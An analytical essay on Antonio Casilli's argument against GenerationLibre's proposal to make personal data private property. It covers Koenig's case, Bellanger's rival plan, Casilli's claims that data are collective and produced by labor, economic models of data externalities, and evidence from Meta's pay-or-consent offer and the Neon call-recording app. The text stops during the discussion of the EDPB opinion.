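# Antonio Casilli's case against private ownership of personal data

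## The 2018 proposal to make personal data private property

In January 2018 the French liberal think tank GenerationLibre proposed that people should legally own their personal data and be free to sell them. Its founder and then president, the philosopher and novelist Gaspard Koenig, argued that companies such as Facebook and Google profit from a raw material that users supply without pay. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at Télécom Paris who studies the work behind digital services, opposes the proposal. He argues that personal data come from social relations and labor, so the remedy should be collective bargaining and labor rights rather than a market of individual sellers.

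European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name or the location of someone's phone. A platform is a company, such as Facebook or Google, that connects groups of users and collects data on what they do. The main law on personal data is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. An independent authority, the CNIL, enforces it in France and can fine companies that break it.

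French and European law give people rights over their personal data but do not make them its owners. Under the GDPR, a person can in certain circumstances make a company erase data or hand it over in a form that another service can use. An owner could also sell the data outright and keep the income. Léger, Landreau and colleagues (2018), a group assembled by GenerationLibre, write in *Mes data sont à moi* that the GDPR makes companies guardians of data without creating a true ownership regime. They see property as the logical next step.

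### The case for ownership

Koenig, who wrote the introduction to the report of 25 January 2018, starts with the bargain people make when they click "OK" on a platform's terms of use. They get a free service, and the platform gets data, which it uses mainly to sell targeted advertising. Koenig grants the economist Jean Tirole's point that the free service is a kind of payment, but objects that users never really agreed to the price. According to a Carnegie Mellon study he cites, the average American accepts nearly 1,500 such contracts a year and would need 76 days to read them. Users also can't negotiate the contracts, and the price is zero for everyone, however much they contribute.

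Koenig blames a gap in the law. He describes personal data as *res nullius*, the Roman-law term for a thing without an owner, which the first taker may keep. Platforms gather this data into databases, which intellectual property law protects. So the company that collects the data holds something close to property, while the person the data describes holds none. This is the best part of his case, and it would stand even if the data were worth very little.

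Koenig thinks personal data is worth a great deal. He cites the Boston Consulting Group, which forecast in 2012 that the value of personal data in Europe could reach €1 trillion by 2020, or 8% of European GDP. This figure is for the whole continent and doesn't indicate how much one person could earn by selling their data.

Koenig compares the problem to a common pasture overgrazed by too many herds and describes three possible responses. The first is for the state to seize the pasture. A national agency would pool and encrypt everyone's data and release them to companies on conditions. Koenig calls this digital communism and thinks it would give the government excessive means of control. The second is to leave the pasture open but place duties on the shepherds, as European regulators have done. Their guiding idea is "informational self-determination", a principle from Germany's constitutional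 court that each person should decide how others use his or her data. Koenig expects this approach to bring endless litigation and slower innovation, and to pay users nothing. He prefers the third response, which is to divide the pasture into private plots and let the owners trade, with personal rights still in force.

The comparison with a shared pasture is weaker than it looks, because grass that one sheep has eaten is gone, whereas any number of companies can use the same data at once. *My data are mine* (Léger, Landreau and colleagues, 2018) concedes this in an annex to its April 2018 English edition, which calls data non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for the next. Since data doesn't run out, any tragedy here would lie in who gets the money and the control.

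In GenerationLibre's press release *Mes data sont à moi* (2018), Koenig said that users would either keep their data and pay for access to the platform, or sell their data to Facebook at a market price. Léger and colleagues illustrate this choice with two drivers who use the same free traffic app. Camille drives a truck all over France and supplies the app with data every day. Gérard, who is retired, drives only on Sundays. If they owned their data, Camille could demand payment, and Gérard could pay a fee to keep his movements private.

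The scheme follows the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose paper with several economists proposed treating data as labor. The English edition instead classes data as capital, on the ground that people generate them without effort. Casilli would contest this classification.

### How a data market would work

The report contains more than one legal route to ownership because different contributors wrote separate parts. Nicolas Binctin, a law professor, thinks existing French property law already provides most of the basis for owning data. In French law, a person who possesses a movable thing can generally claim to own it. Possession requires physical control and the will to act as owner, and Binctin argues that someone who keeps data secret, or controls access to them, has both. Such a person could sell the data or rent them out. But on this theory ownership lasts only as long as the control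 does. Koenig's complaint is that users have lost control of their data, and the theory helps them least in that situation.

Isabelle Landreau, a lawyer at the Paris bar, looks instead for a licence that would bring in money after the data have left home. She tries out three models:

- People could register their data as a trademark and license it to, say, an insurer. Registration costs money, though, and it would freeze data that change all the time.
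- The law could treat data as a creative work, with a new "right of digital collection" and a percentage or lump sum for the user. Landreau admits that it is hard to find anything original, as copyright requires, in a telephone number.
- The law could treat each citizen as the producer of a database. He or she would declare to the CNIL which category of data is on offer and for what purpose, then license it to an intermediary that resells the use and passes back small payments.

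Landreau considers the database model easy to set up because the CNIL already exists and could police it. The model would still require a change in the law. The database right protects databases that required a substantial investment, so she would have to count a person's ordinary life as such an investment.

Gérard Peliks, a security engineer, and Lucas Léger, the think tank's research director, propose using a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies so that nobody can easily alter a past entry. The data would stay with the owner or a broker, and the ledger would hold only a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file to identify it. A "smart contract", a program that runs automatically once its conditions are met, would grant the right to use the data and pay the owner. Since a single item is worth almost nothing, the payments would be tiny and very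 numerous. "Data retailers" would combine the data of many people and find buyers.

In the report's imagined 2022, a 19-year-old called Alice opens a social media account and sees two prices beside each type of data, one the platform would pay her for it and one she would pay to keep it private. At the end of the year, her broker works out who owes whom.

Peliks and Léger acknowledge several obstacles. Public blockchains could not yet handle so many tiny transactions affordably. A thief could steal the key that proves a person's identity. The most serious obstacle is that buyers can copy what they buy, and no technical device stops them. They cite Sci-Hub, a pirate library of academic articles that has continued to operate despite American court rulings. A ledger could show that someone holds a copy without permission, but it could not get the copy back. Peliks and Léger suggest building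 a market in rights of use before any market in the data themselves.

Binctin also proposes taxing the exchange of data for services. Tax law treats barter as a double sale, and value added tax (VAT) can be due on it. He argues that a platform that gives a service in return for data is bartering, so it should declare a value for the exchange and pay VAT. He would base the tax on the volume of data a company collects, with location counting for more than age, and would set the rules at European level.

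Binctin's reasoning fits poorly in a report on private ownership. He argues that only masses of data have value, so the relevant value is collective and part of it should go to public budgets. He sets aside the idea of paying users for each item as too complex, but a few pages later his co-authors design a system to do that. The report includes a notice that its authors do not necessarily endorse one another's parts. Léger and colleagues promise an econometric model of what people might earn, but the report contains no estimate.

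### The objection from human dignity

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, had already rejected data ownership in a 2014 study of digital technology and fundamental rights. As Koenig quotes it, the court held that ownership would mean giving up the "logic of protection", under which the state shields the individual. It also feared legal trouble for public authorities, which would have to show that they collected citizens' data for a public purpose. Koenig hopes for that second consequence, and would like the state, including its intelligence services, to explain its files to a judge.

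Behind the court's position Koenig sees an old doctrine of French law. Nobody may trade in the human person, data emanate from the person, and so data must stay off the market as well. He answers it in four ways:

- *Empirical.* Companies already make enormous profits from data, and he asks what sort of dignity requires that users get no share.
- *Legal.* Property is chiefly a means of control. An owner can refuse to sell, and people can only truly give what they own.
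- *Moral.* A mature society should replace protection with responsibility and trust citizens to decide about their own data.
- *Philosophical.* Modern freedom begins with self-ownership, John Locke's idea that every man has a property in his own person.

The empirical reply exposes a real inconsistency, but strict limits on what companies may do with data would fix it as well as a market would. The legal reply is stronger because it answers the objection that ownership pushes people into selling their data, but it assumes they can afford to refuse. When Bellanger and Koenig debated the scheme publicly in *Données personnelles* (2018), Koenig responded to this difficulty with another of his proposals, a universal basic income, which would make the scheme depend on a second, large reform.

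The moral and philosophical replies will mostly persuade people who already share Koenig's liberalism. He seems to know this, since he then calls the quarrel unnecessary, arguing that the law can treat data as things separate from the person, as it treats ideas in intellectual property. Yet the same report's summary describes the taking of data as a plunder of ourselves. Koenig needs data to be separate enough from a person for her to sell them, but still connected enough to her that they belong to her rather than to the platform that recorded them.

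The proposal did not persuade the officials in charge in 2018. According to Koenig, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then president of the CNIL, told him at once that people would end up selling their kidneys. Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs, also opposed data ownership. Koenig answered the kidney objection by arguing that the limits on what people may sell change, since Americans may sell their blood plasma, and that a person's work is also an extension of the person.

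### Bellanger's rival plan

Pierre Bellanger, founder and head of the radio station Skyrock, was a more awkward opponent for Koenig because he had defended a similar position in a 2014 book on digital sovereignty. In their debate, he explained that he changed his mind when he saw that almost no data tell us about only one person. He compares data to a ball of wool, which unwinds when you pull one end, rather than a bag of marbles, from which anyone can take one and leave the rest. A diary contains other people's appointments and a genome reveals a good deal about relatives, so someone who sells such data also sells what belongs to others.

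He also argues that a single owner would end up with all the data. Under Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb, the value of a network grows with the square of its size. If *n* items of data are worth *n*², one more adds 2*n* + 1, so a company with a million items gains about a thousand times as much from the next one as a company with a thousand. The company with the most data can therefore outbid all the others. This conclusion depends on Metcalfe's law, which is doubtful for data. Léger and colleagues point out that in advertising, more observations do not always bring a better return.

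Bellanger wants the law to treat data as a common good held in *indivision*, the French regime under which several people have rights in one undivided thing. Neither the state nor any collective body would own the data, and individuals would keep rights in them. Public authorities would control the encryption. A court order would give access to the key to a person's identity, and an agency such as the CNIL would authorize access to the profiles that companies compile. Two deputies, Batho and Grandguillaume, had proposed something similar during the passage of the Digital Republic bill, which became law in 2016. *Amendement n° CL125* would have declared linked data on several people a common good that belongs to no one, but nobody moved it.

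Koenig replied that technology would soon make it possible to divide shared data. Facial recognition could let each person in a group photograph decide whether to be recognized and whether to charge for it. He also preferred expropriation, with its limits and rights of appeal, to a common good that the state might control without any check. The worry is fair, since Bellanger's plan relies heavily on the state. Koenig was less convincing on the main point. He offered his own location on the traffic app Waze as data about nobody else, but Waze uses a driver's location because it reveals the traffic, which is made up of other drivers.

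Alain Grangé-Cabane, a member of the Conseil d'État, asked Koenig from the audience whether a buyer would also acquire the right to have the data erased, or the power to consent to new uses. Koenig accepted that some fundamental rights could not be sold and said he had in mind a transfer like that of copyright, with the details still open. Bellanger had already observed that the GDPR ties consent to a specific purpose, so each new use or resale would need fresh consent. Together, these limits make the proposed transaction look more like a licence than a sale.

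### The proposal since 2019

In September 2019, GenerationLibre published a second report, *Aux data, citoyens !*, on the economics of data ownership. The economists Leger and Bentata (2019) start from the "privacy paradox", in which people tell pollsters that they care about their data and then give them away. They argue that users do this because they see no price and cannot judge what they are giving, and that ownership would create a price. Syntec Numérique, a trade association of digital companies, supported the publication without endorsing its conclusions.

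GenerationLibre's press release *Aux data, citoyens !* (2019) summarizes two models. In the "contractualist" model, users must either share their data with a service or pay to use it. The "proprietarist" model gives each user a data wallet and lets them authorize each use of their data separately. Leger and Bentata consider the contractualist model feasible in the short term and the proprietarist model more ambitious, since it makes users entrepreneurs of their own data.

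Under the contractualist model, data become a means of payment and no one need receive cash, which is far from the 2018 hope that Facebook would pay its users. Platforms have since made similar offers without any property right. Alongside the €1,000 billion figure, the report includes Facebook's average advertising revenue per European user, which was €32 a year. The report also raises a difficulty for its own remedy, because if only aggregated data have value, as Leger and Bentata write, a user who is offered a price still has little way to tell whether it is a good one.

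The think tank still defends ownership in 2026, though for a different reason. On 20 May, Génération Libre (2026) called for a property right over personal data in the Civil Code and recalled its 2018 report. The release, which does not mention Koenig, presents a note by Grégory Lenne on data leaks. Companies and public bodies now report 24 leaks a day to the CNIL. Lenne argues that fines go to the state and leave the victims with nothing. In his view, if people owned their data, they could claim compensation directly after a leak, and companies would have to invest in security or pay through civil liability and insurance.

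Victims of data leaks need a better remedy, but they may not need to own their data to get one. The GDPR already gives them a right to compensation. To receive it, they must prove both the harm and its cause, as the National Rally deputy Alexandre Dufosset pointed out in *Fuites de données personnelles*, a written question to the government in June 2026. Dufosset cited the think tank's note, but he asked for minimum security standards and automatic compensation rather than ownership.

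## Casilli's argument that personal data are collective and produced by labor

Casilli opposed private ownership of personal data well before GenerationLibre proposed it. In *Vie privée en réseau*, slides for a talk on 17 June 2013, Casilli (2013) warned of new social conflicts over attempts to turn the civil right to privacy into a commercial right to own personal data. In *Quatre thèses sur la surveillance numérique de masse*, Casilli (2014) attacked such plans as the "privatization of privacy". The essay appeared in the Conseil d'État's 2014 study, the same volume in which the court rejected data ownership. Casilli named Jaron Lanier, whose work later inspired GenerationLibre, as his opponent.

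Casilli returned to the subject in *Le Monde* with Paola Tubaro, a sociologist at the CNRS, the French national research organization. Their article, *Notre vie privée, un concept négociable* (Casilli and Tubaro 2018), appeared in a supplement on the CNIL's fortieth anniversary on 22 January 2018, three days before GenerationLibre's report, so it is not a reply to the report. It already rejects ownership of data as a goal for regulators, but names neither Koenig nor the think tank. *La plateformisation comme mise au travail des usagers* (Casilli 2018), a chapter that grew out of a 2016 talk, does not name them either. Although the two positions conflict directly, Koenig disputed the Conseil d'État's study in his introduction without mentioning Casilli's essay in it.

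Casilli does not number his premises. Put in order, they are:

1. Personal data usually describe several people at once, and many parties hold copies.
2. Privacy therefore depends on negotiation among all these people and organizations, and a trade of data for services is only part of it.
3. Platforms influence what users do, and so they influence which data exist.
4. Data gain value when users and paid workers tag and sort them, and this activity is labor.

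Casilli concludes that the law should regulate the relations in which people produce data, including their working conditions, instead of giving each person a right to sell their data.

### Data that describe several people

Casilli gives his simplest example in his part of *Se réapproprier Internet* (Ertzscheid, Aufrère and Casilli, 2019), which discusses how people might regain control of the internet. Someone who shares a photograph of himself also reveals who is with him and who else looks at it. Casilli infers that personal data are never completely personal and are a common resource.

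Casilli and Tubaro had earlier written that "there is nothing more collective than a personal datum." They stressed that copies are held on friends' Facebook profiles, in shops' purchase records and in the systems intelligence services use to capture internet traffic.

The photograph supports this claim better than the copies do, because a novel also exists in thousands of copies in other people's homes and still has one copyright holder. Individual ownership faces the problem Bellanger raised, that any of the people in a record might sell it against the wishes of the rest. This problem is more serious for some data than for others. A list of contacts plainly involves other people, while a night's heart rate from a sports bracelet mostly concerns the wearer. Even so, an insurer might use the heart rate to make guesses about similar people, an effect economists call a data externality.

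Shared facts also do not rule out property altogether. Heirs can own a house together, and Bellanger wanted French law to treat data similarly. Casilli's example counts against giving data a sole owner who may sell them without asking anyone else.

### Privacy as negotiation

In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defined privacy as the right to be let alone. Casilli calls the idea behind this definition "privacy as penetration". On this view, each person has a core of secrets surrounded by circles of less sensitive facts, and an outsider violates privacy by breaking in. Casilli and Tubaro think France's 1978 data protection law rests on the same idea. The 2013 slides also include an intermediate view from the psychologist Irwin Altman, who in 1977 described privacy as regulation, in which people keep intruders out but also manage what they disclose.

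Casilli uses the term "privacy as negotiation". In the 2014 essay, he describes how a new member of a social network first works out who is present and what the customs are. She then reveals a little, watches how others react, and uses their reactions to decide what to show and what to keep back. On this account, a fact becomes private only in a particular setting, through dealings with other people.

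Users also negotiate on a larger scale by forming associations and pressure groups that confront companies and governments. Casilli and Tubaro mention an Indian campaign against the use of data by Free Basics, a Facebook app. They also mention the complaint by the group Europe-v-Facebook that led to the end of Safe Harbor, an agreement that let Facebook move Europeans' data to the United States.

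Casilli and Tubaro see the exchange of data for a service, such as checking a route on a GPS or arranging a date on Tinder, as only the most basic sense of negotiation. They consider it misleading and politically short-sighted to look only at this exchange, because users also fight over its terms. GenerationLibre's 2019 "contractualist" model, in which users pay with either data or money, is limited to this basic sense.

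This part of the argument has a gap, because Casilli uses "negotiation" for two different activities. A user who adjusts her posts to her friends' reactions is not bargaining with Facebook, and her doing so is little evidence that users can bargain with the company. The Safe Harbor case also fits his thesis imperfectly, since it began with a complaint by one man, the Austrian activist Max Schrems, who relied on his own legal rights. Casilli does leave room for individual rights. He calls collective negotiation inseparable from individual liberties, which he says the law must protect to balance the parties' bargaining power.

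Casilli leaves more room for property than his attack on "privatization" suggests. He and Tubaro describe privacy as close to a "bundle of rights", a phrase lawyers often use for property itself, to be shared among citizens, the state and digital companies. In the 2018 chapter, Casilli writes that terms of use should specify when users have property rights in the data and content they produce. He consistently opposes a narrower form of ownership, in which one person alone holds data as an asset and can sell it at will.

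### How platforms shape the data

In his introduction to the 2018 report, Koenig takes up the cliché that data are the oil of the twenty-first century and asks who owns the oil. He answers that it belongs to its primary producer, the user. This assumes that users produce their data on their own and that platforms then collect the data.

Casilli and Tubaro doubt this. Two people may become contacts on a social network on their own initiative, or because a recommendation algorithm suggested it. They ask whether the two kinds of contact are equivalent, and who has rights over the information the new relationship generates. They leave both questions open. They want regulators to examine how data are produced, including the business models and software involved, as well as the terms of use.

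In the 2018 chapter, Casilli regards the notifications telling users to click, log in or rate a product as orders to carry out tasks. He proposes that terms of use should in some cases recognize a "technical parasubordination", a phrase adapted from the category in Italian labor law for people who are formally independent but depend on a client. Platforms also control who sees what. By Casilli's figures, the share of people who saw a given Facebook post without paid promotion fell from 12% to 6.2% between October 2013 and February 2014. For official pages with more than 500,000 likes, it was 2.1%. Facebook offered to restore the lost audience for a fee.

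The implications for ownership are less clear. If an algorithm helped to create a contact, the company that runs it could claim part of the credit and, under a property regime, perhaps part of the data. So the example does not favor users in particular, but it does undermine Koenig's picture of a single primary producer. It also gives a reason to regulate platform design, whoever owns the data.

### Tagging, sorting and microwork

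Casilli and Tubaro illustrate the last premise with holiday photographs. Once a photograph has a tag identifying the place, a platform can sell the information to advertisers or use it to train a system that suggests the next trip. Users sometimes add the tags themselves, but companies also pay other people a few cents to do it through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for microwork, meaning small tasks paid by the piece. Many of these workers live in developing countries. Casilli's 2018 chapter lists the Philippines, Pakistan, India, China and Bangladesh as the largest suppliers of microwork, and the United States, Canada, Australia, France and Britain as the largest buyers.

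Casilli calls both activities "digital labor", meaning paid or unpaid work that platforms break into small tasks and that produces data from which they draw value. He keeps the English word "digital" because people do this work with their fingers, by clicking.

Casilli's best evidence that the paid and unpaid versions of this labor belong together is reCAPTCHA, a test for keeping automated programs out of websites. To log in, people had to type distorted words, many of them from scanned books, that Google's software could not read. Each user transcribed a little of Google Books without knowing it. Mechanical Turk paid people for much the same task. Casilli points out that the test's designer, Luis von Ahn, described the users as a "workforce".

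In the 1970s and 1980s, the Canadian media scholar Dallas Smythe argued that broadcasters sell their audiences to advertisers. In *Digital Labor*, Casilli (2015) adds that online audiences also produce the data being sold, which makes them both merchandise and workers. He rewrites the saying "if it's free, you are the product" as "if it's free, you are working there".

Microwork raises a problem for Koenig that is separate from the collective nature of data. If a worker in the Philippines labels a French family's holiday photographs, the family could sell the data under GenerationLibre's scheme because the data describe them. The worker who made the data useful would own nothing, because property in personal data, unlike labor rights, does not depend on who did the work.

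The same distinction somewhat complicates Casilli's argument, which groups the family and the worker together as producers of data. The worker needs better pay and a contract, but the family may care far more about who sees the photographs, and labor law does little to regulate that.

### Why he does not want users paid by the click

Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and their co-authors also describe data as labor. According to GenerationLibre's summary, their paper *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* proposes that internet companies pay people for the use of their data. Casilli agrees that users create value and that platforms keep it, so he needs further premises to avoid the conclusion that platforms should pay each user for each contribution.

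One objection concerns bargaining power. In the 2018 chapter, Casilli predicts that users paid by the task would face one-sided contracts and falling rates because each would negotiate alone with a very large company. Microwork, an existing market in clicks, offers some evidence for this because it pays very little. But low pay is not a decisive objection. Casilli says the law could set a minimum hourly rate for microworkers, and a supporter of Lanier could likewise ask for a minimum price for data.

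A second premise is that wages are only one way to recognize work. Casilli uses the sociologist Alexandra Bidet's phrase "wage prism" for the habit of judging every productive activity by the standards of salaried employment. He fears that focusing only on pay distracts from other things workers have won, such as insurance against illness and the right to organize. Lanier and his co-authors could accept this and still want users to be paid.

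Casilli also worries that payment would change why people go online. Some companies already reward people for using their services. Microsoft, for example, offered British users of its Bing search engine vouchers for films and music. If money replaced every social reason for going online, he argues, all users would come to resemble microworkers, who earn a few cents per task. He gives little evidence for this prediction.

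Casilli argues that connected groups produce the value of personal data together. If a photograph is useful because of the people in it, the people who react to it and the workers who label it, there may be no correct price for one person's share. Casilli can therefore reject payment per click and still support paying people. He favors an unconditional income, funded by taxes on platforms, that does not depend on how much anyone uses the internet.

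### Is ordinary internet use really labor?

Dominique Cardon, the sociologist who wrote the other half of the 2015 book on digital labor, doubts that ordinary internet use is labor at all. People post pictures and write comments for pleasure, friendship or recognition, and few think of it as work. Casilli acknowledges that he goes against two decades of research by writers such as Yochai Benkler and Howard Rheingold, which emphasized sharing and generosity online.

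Casilli replies that generosity and exploitation can coexist. He follows the media theorist Richard Barbrook, who compared the web to the gift exchanges described by the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, in which giving also involves rivalry and self-interest. He also cites the Israeli researcher Eran Fisher, who finds that social networks exploit their users heavily without alienating them much. Platforms extract much value from users, but users hardly feel estranged because the same tools keep them in touch with their friends.

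This shows that an activity can be enjoyable and still be labor. To show that ordinary use is labor, Casilli offers three criteria in the 2015 book:

- It produces value, which the platform's owners appropriate.
- A contract governs it, in the form of the terms of use.
- The platform measures it, through indicators such as popularity and reputation.

The criteria for labor are easy to meet. A shopper with a supermarket loyalty card produces valuable data, accepts terms and collects points, so shopping would be labor too. Casilli might well accept this, since he draws on the sociologist Marie-Anne Dujarier, who argues that companies put consumers to work, for instance by having them serve as their own cashiers. He goes further, suggesting that simply being connected could be the purest form of digital labor. Labor would then include a phone sending its location while its owner sleeps, and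 it is unclear what working conditions the law would protect in that case.

Cardon's doubt is therefore convincing for data that people give off passively, but much less so for reCAPTCHA or tagging, where users do work that other people are paid to do. Casilli concedes the lack of effort that led GenerationLibre to class data as capital, describing digital labor as a contribution of low intensity and low expertise, but he denies that this matters.

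Even if Casilli is wrong that personal data are produced by labor, much of his case against Koenig could still hold. A group photograph, for example, reveals facts about several people whether or not anyone worked to produce it.

### Can an owner refuse to sell?

Koenig's best answer to critics of a data market is that owners don't have to take part in it. GenerationLibre (2018) repeated the point in a May press release that defined ownership as having a choice.

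Casilli does not address this point directly, but his account of data suggests a reply. If two friends appear in a photograph and one refuses to sell it, the refusal achieves little when the other sells her copy. The law could require the consent of everyone in the picture, but this would give each person a veto and make sales slow and expensive. Koenig has to choose between a right to refuse that others can easily defeat and a market in which many sales need several people's consent. The problem is smaller for data that concern mainly one person.

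In the 2014 essay, Casilli distinguishes an "Internet of publication", what people choose to post, from an "Internet of emission", the data that smart meters, household appliances, vehicles and street cameras send out with little or no chance for anyone to change the settings. A right to refuse does little for people if nobody asks their permission, though Koenig could fairly respond that ownership would oblige companies to ask. Casilli also points out that governments buy citizens' data for surveillance, and argues that private ownership would leave citizens with even less power to resist them.

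These points also count against Europe's existing consent rules, because a person who withholds consent under the GDPR cannot stop a friend from giving it for a shared record. In *Four Theses on Digital Mass Surveillance and the Negotiation Of Privacy*, the English version of the essay, Casilli (2015) predicts that laws resting on individual rights will be "nothing but a paper tiger" as connected devices spread. That seems too strong, given what Schrems achieved with such rights.

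GenerationLibre has only partly answered the claim that data are collective. In the 2018 report, Koenig attacks digital communism, but his target is a national data agency, which Casilli does not propose. Koenig came closer in his debate with Bellanger, where he made a suggestion about facial recognition that would deal with the faces in a group photograph. It would not hide who looked at the photograph, which is half of Casilli's example, or settle who has rights over a contact that an algorithm suggested.

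## Evidence on whether selling data would help individuals

Koenig and Casilli disagree about three factual questions: whether one person's data can be priced separately, how much a seller would earn, and whether letting users choose between paying and giving data puts them in control. Evidence from economists, regulators and companies supports Casilli on the first question and suggests that sellers would earn little. It also counts, though less decisively, against the kind of choice GenerationLibre proposed.

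### Can one person's data have a separate price?

When two people's data are closely related, a sale by one lowers the price the other can get. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example of one platform and two users. Each user owns her data from the start, as Koenig would want, and can refuse to sell it.

The platform wants to predict what each user likes or will do. It values this information at 1, while User 1 values keeping it private at 0.5. User 2 cares more about privacy and values it at, say, 5. The platform makes each of them an offer to take or leave, and the reasoning then runs as follows:

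1. User 1 sells, because the information is worth more to the platform than her privacy is to her.
2. If the two users' data are almost perfectly correlated, the platform can now predict User 2 nearly as well as User 1.
3. User 2 has almost nothing left to protect, so she accepts a price close to zero.
4. Her sale reveals almost everything about User 1, so User 1 can't get more than a price close to zero either.

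The platform buys both users' data for almost nothing, even though User 2 values her privacy at five times what the information is worth. This happens because each user's sale also reveals information about the other, an effect called a data externality.

In a second version, the data describe each person imperfectly and both users place the same value, *v*, on privacy. If the correlation between them is ρ, the platform pays each user:

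*v*(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

The model gives these results:

| Correlation | Price each user receives | Her net result, compared with no sales at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50*v* | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41*v* | −0.13*v* |
| 0.9 | 0.22*v* | −0.41*v* |
| Close to 1 | 0.17*v* | −0.50*v* |

When the two users' data are uncorrelated, each user's data remove half of the platform's uncertainty about her, and the price exactly covers that loss of privacy. As the correlation rises, the price still covers the harm to her from her own sale, but not the harm from the other user's sale. Both users can therefore accept the offer and end up worse off than if neither had sold.

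When the correlation is above about 0.85, the platform pays less for both users' data than it would for one user's alone. When the correlation is almost perfect, the platform will buy the data even if the users value their privacy at nearly four times what the information is worth to the platform.

The users would do better if they could coordinate. At any price below half of *v*, neither would sell if she expected the other to refuse. This result gives some support to collective bargaining, and even to data strikes, but not to individual ownership.

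These results depend on several assumptions. The basic model has a single platform that knows how much each user values her privacy. Users care about how accurately the platform can predict them, and each person's data improve its predictions less when others have already shared theirs. The platform keeps the gains from prediction, apart from what it pays users in money or free services. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and may reduce welfare further.

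The correlation between people's data matters more than any of these assumptions. If the people who care most about privacy have data unrelated to anyone else's, the market works efficiently. In another example, ten people value their privacy slightly less than the platform values their information, and ten others value it more. Even a fairly small correlation between the two groups' data can make the market do more harm than good. How far prices would fall in practice depends on how strongly real people's data are correlated.

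Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) reach a more mixed result in *The Economics of Social Data*, which studies an intermediary that trades in consumers' data. If everyone has the same underlying tastes, the intermediary can learn almost as much without any one person's data as with it. Its business is then profitable, but under some conditions it leaves consumers worse off.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which a data market collects too little data. This can happen when people's tastes are unrelated but their data all contain the same error, like bathroom scales of one brand that all read two kilos too high. Pooling many readings helps to correct the error. Consumers may gain from this sharing, but no intermediary can profit from arranging it. In both cases, the value of one person's data depends on who else has shared.

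Disclosing data can also affect people who have never dealt with the company that holds it. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm whose disclosure of data it already holds affects the prices that other sellers charge people with correlated data. Owning their own data would not protect those people, because they take no part in the transaction.

The economics on this question favors Casilli's premise that personal data are collective. It does not show that data are labor, because the users in the two-user model do no work and only have characteristics that a platform wants to predict.

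Acemoglu and colleagues also differ from Casilli on remedies. They consider taxes on data sales and propose a mediator who would alter each person's data so that it no longer reveals anything about others. If a mediator could do this well, Koenig's market would be much less harmful.

### How much would a seller earn?

The available figures suggest that people would earn little from ordinary use of a social network. GenerationLibre's 2019 report put Facebook's average advertising revenue at €32 a year per European user, or €2.67 a month. The €1 trillion forecast that Koenig cited would come to about €2,000 for each of some 500 million Europeans. The Facebook figure is now seven years old, so it mainly illustrates how to estimate what a seller might get.

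Even €32 is more than a user's data would sell for. Part of that revenue pays for servers and staff, and advertisers would pay something to reach her without knowing anything about her. Her data are worth only the extra revenue they bring. Suppose ads chosen with very little personal data would earn €20 of the €32. Her data would then add €12 a year, or €1 a month, and the platform would want to keep some of it.

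The seller's share also depends on her bargaining power. A platform that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers has no reason to pay the full value it gets from the data. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the platform pays each user only the minimum they will accept.

Subscription prices are a poor guide to what people could earn from their data, for a similar reason. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, charges Europeans €5.99 a month for an ad-free account on a computer, or about €72 a year. Meta has good reason to charge users more for refusing personalized ads than it would pay them for accepting.

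A few companies have paid individuals for their data, usually for more revealing data. Facebook gave users of an early research app $20 a month in gift cards (Fortune, 2019). It paid users of the app's successor, Study, an undisclosed amount and promised not to sell their information or use it to target ads. These payments went to volunteers for market research, so they give little idea of what Facebook would pay for the data it uses for advertising.

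Neon, an app launched in September 2025, comes closer to the market Koenig imagined. It pays users to record their phone calls and sells the recordings to companies that train AI. Neon advertised a rate of up to 30 cents a minute, according to iDrop News' *This Popular Call Recording App Wasn't Just Selling Your Data*. It also promised users hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year, according to 9to5Mac's *Neon app to sell your audio calls says it will return*. At the top rate, a user would need about 56 hours of calls to earn $1,000.

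That is $18 an hour, far more than the few cents per task that Casilli describes for microwork. This is some evidence against his prediction that individual sellers would be paid very little. But the rate is a maximum, and recorded conversations are scarcer than clicks.

In its first weeks, Neon had climbed close to the top of the iPhone charts when a security flaw forced the company to take the app offline, Gizmodo reported. TechCrunch journalists had found that users could access other people's recordings and transcripts. During the shutdown, users could not withdraw their earnings, according to Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return*. The company survived, and in March 2026 Aiello (2026) described it in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* as paying for calls to train AI.

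A phone call also involves two people, so Neon's product creates a data externality. The company said it recorded only the user's side unless both callers had the app, but half of a conversation can reveal a lot about the other person. According to the security company Malwarebytes in *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), the sales pitch was that companies already know everything about you, so you might as well get paid. User 2 in the two-user example reasons the same way, so she accepts almost nothing for her data.

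This evidence is thin, but for everyday data it favors the critics of a data market. Unusual data can sell for more, and Neon's users could sell their data by contract without a new ownership law. Koenig reasonably replies that the right to choose matters more than the income.

### Does a choice between paying and giving data restore control?

In November 2023, Meta began offering European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice of this kind, known as "pay or consent". They could either let Meta use their personal data for advertising or pay for a version without ads. The subscription initially cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone.

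The offer resembles GenerationLibre's "contractualist" model, but it is an imperfect test of ownership because Meta's users own nothing and receive no cash, and Meta alone sets the price.

Meta introduced the offer because of European law. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the company needed consent for its personalized ads. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms, was also about to require them to get consent before using data from third parties for advertising.

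Regulators soon doubted that users were consenting freely. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on offers like Meta's. According to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*, the Board warned against three things in particular:

- fees so high that they push people into consenting
- harm to people who refuse, such as exclusion from a service
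- all-or-nothing choices

Nordot reported that the Board also urged platforms that charge a fee to consider a free option without behavioral advertising, which selects ads by tracking what people do.

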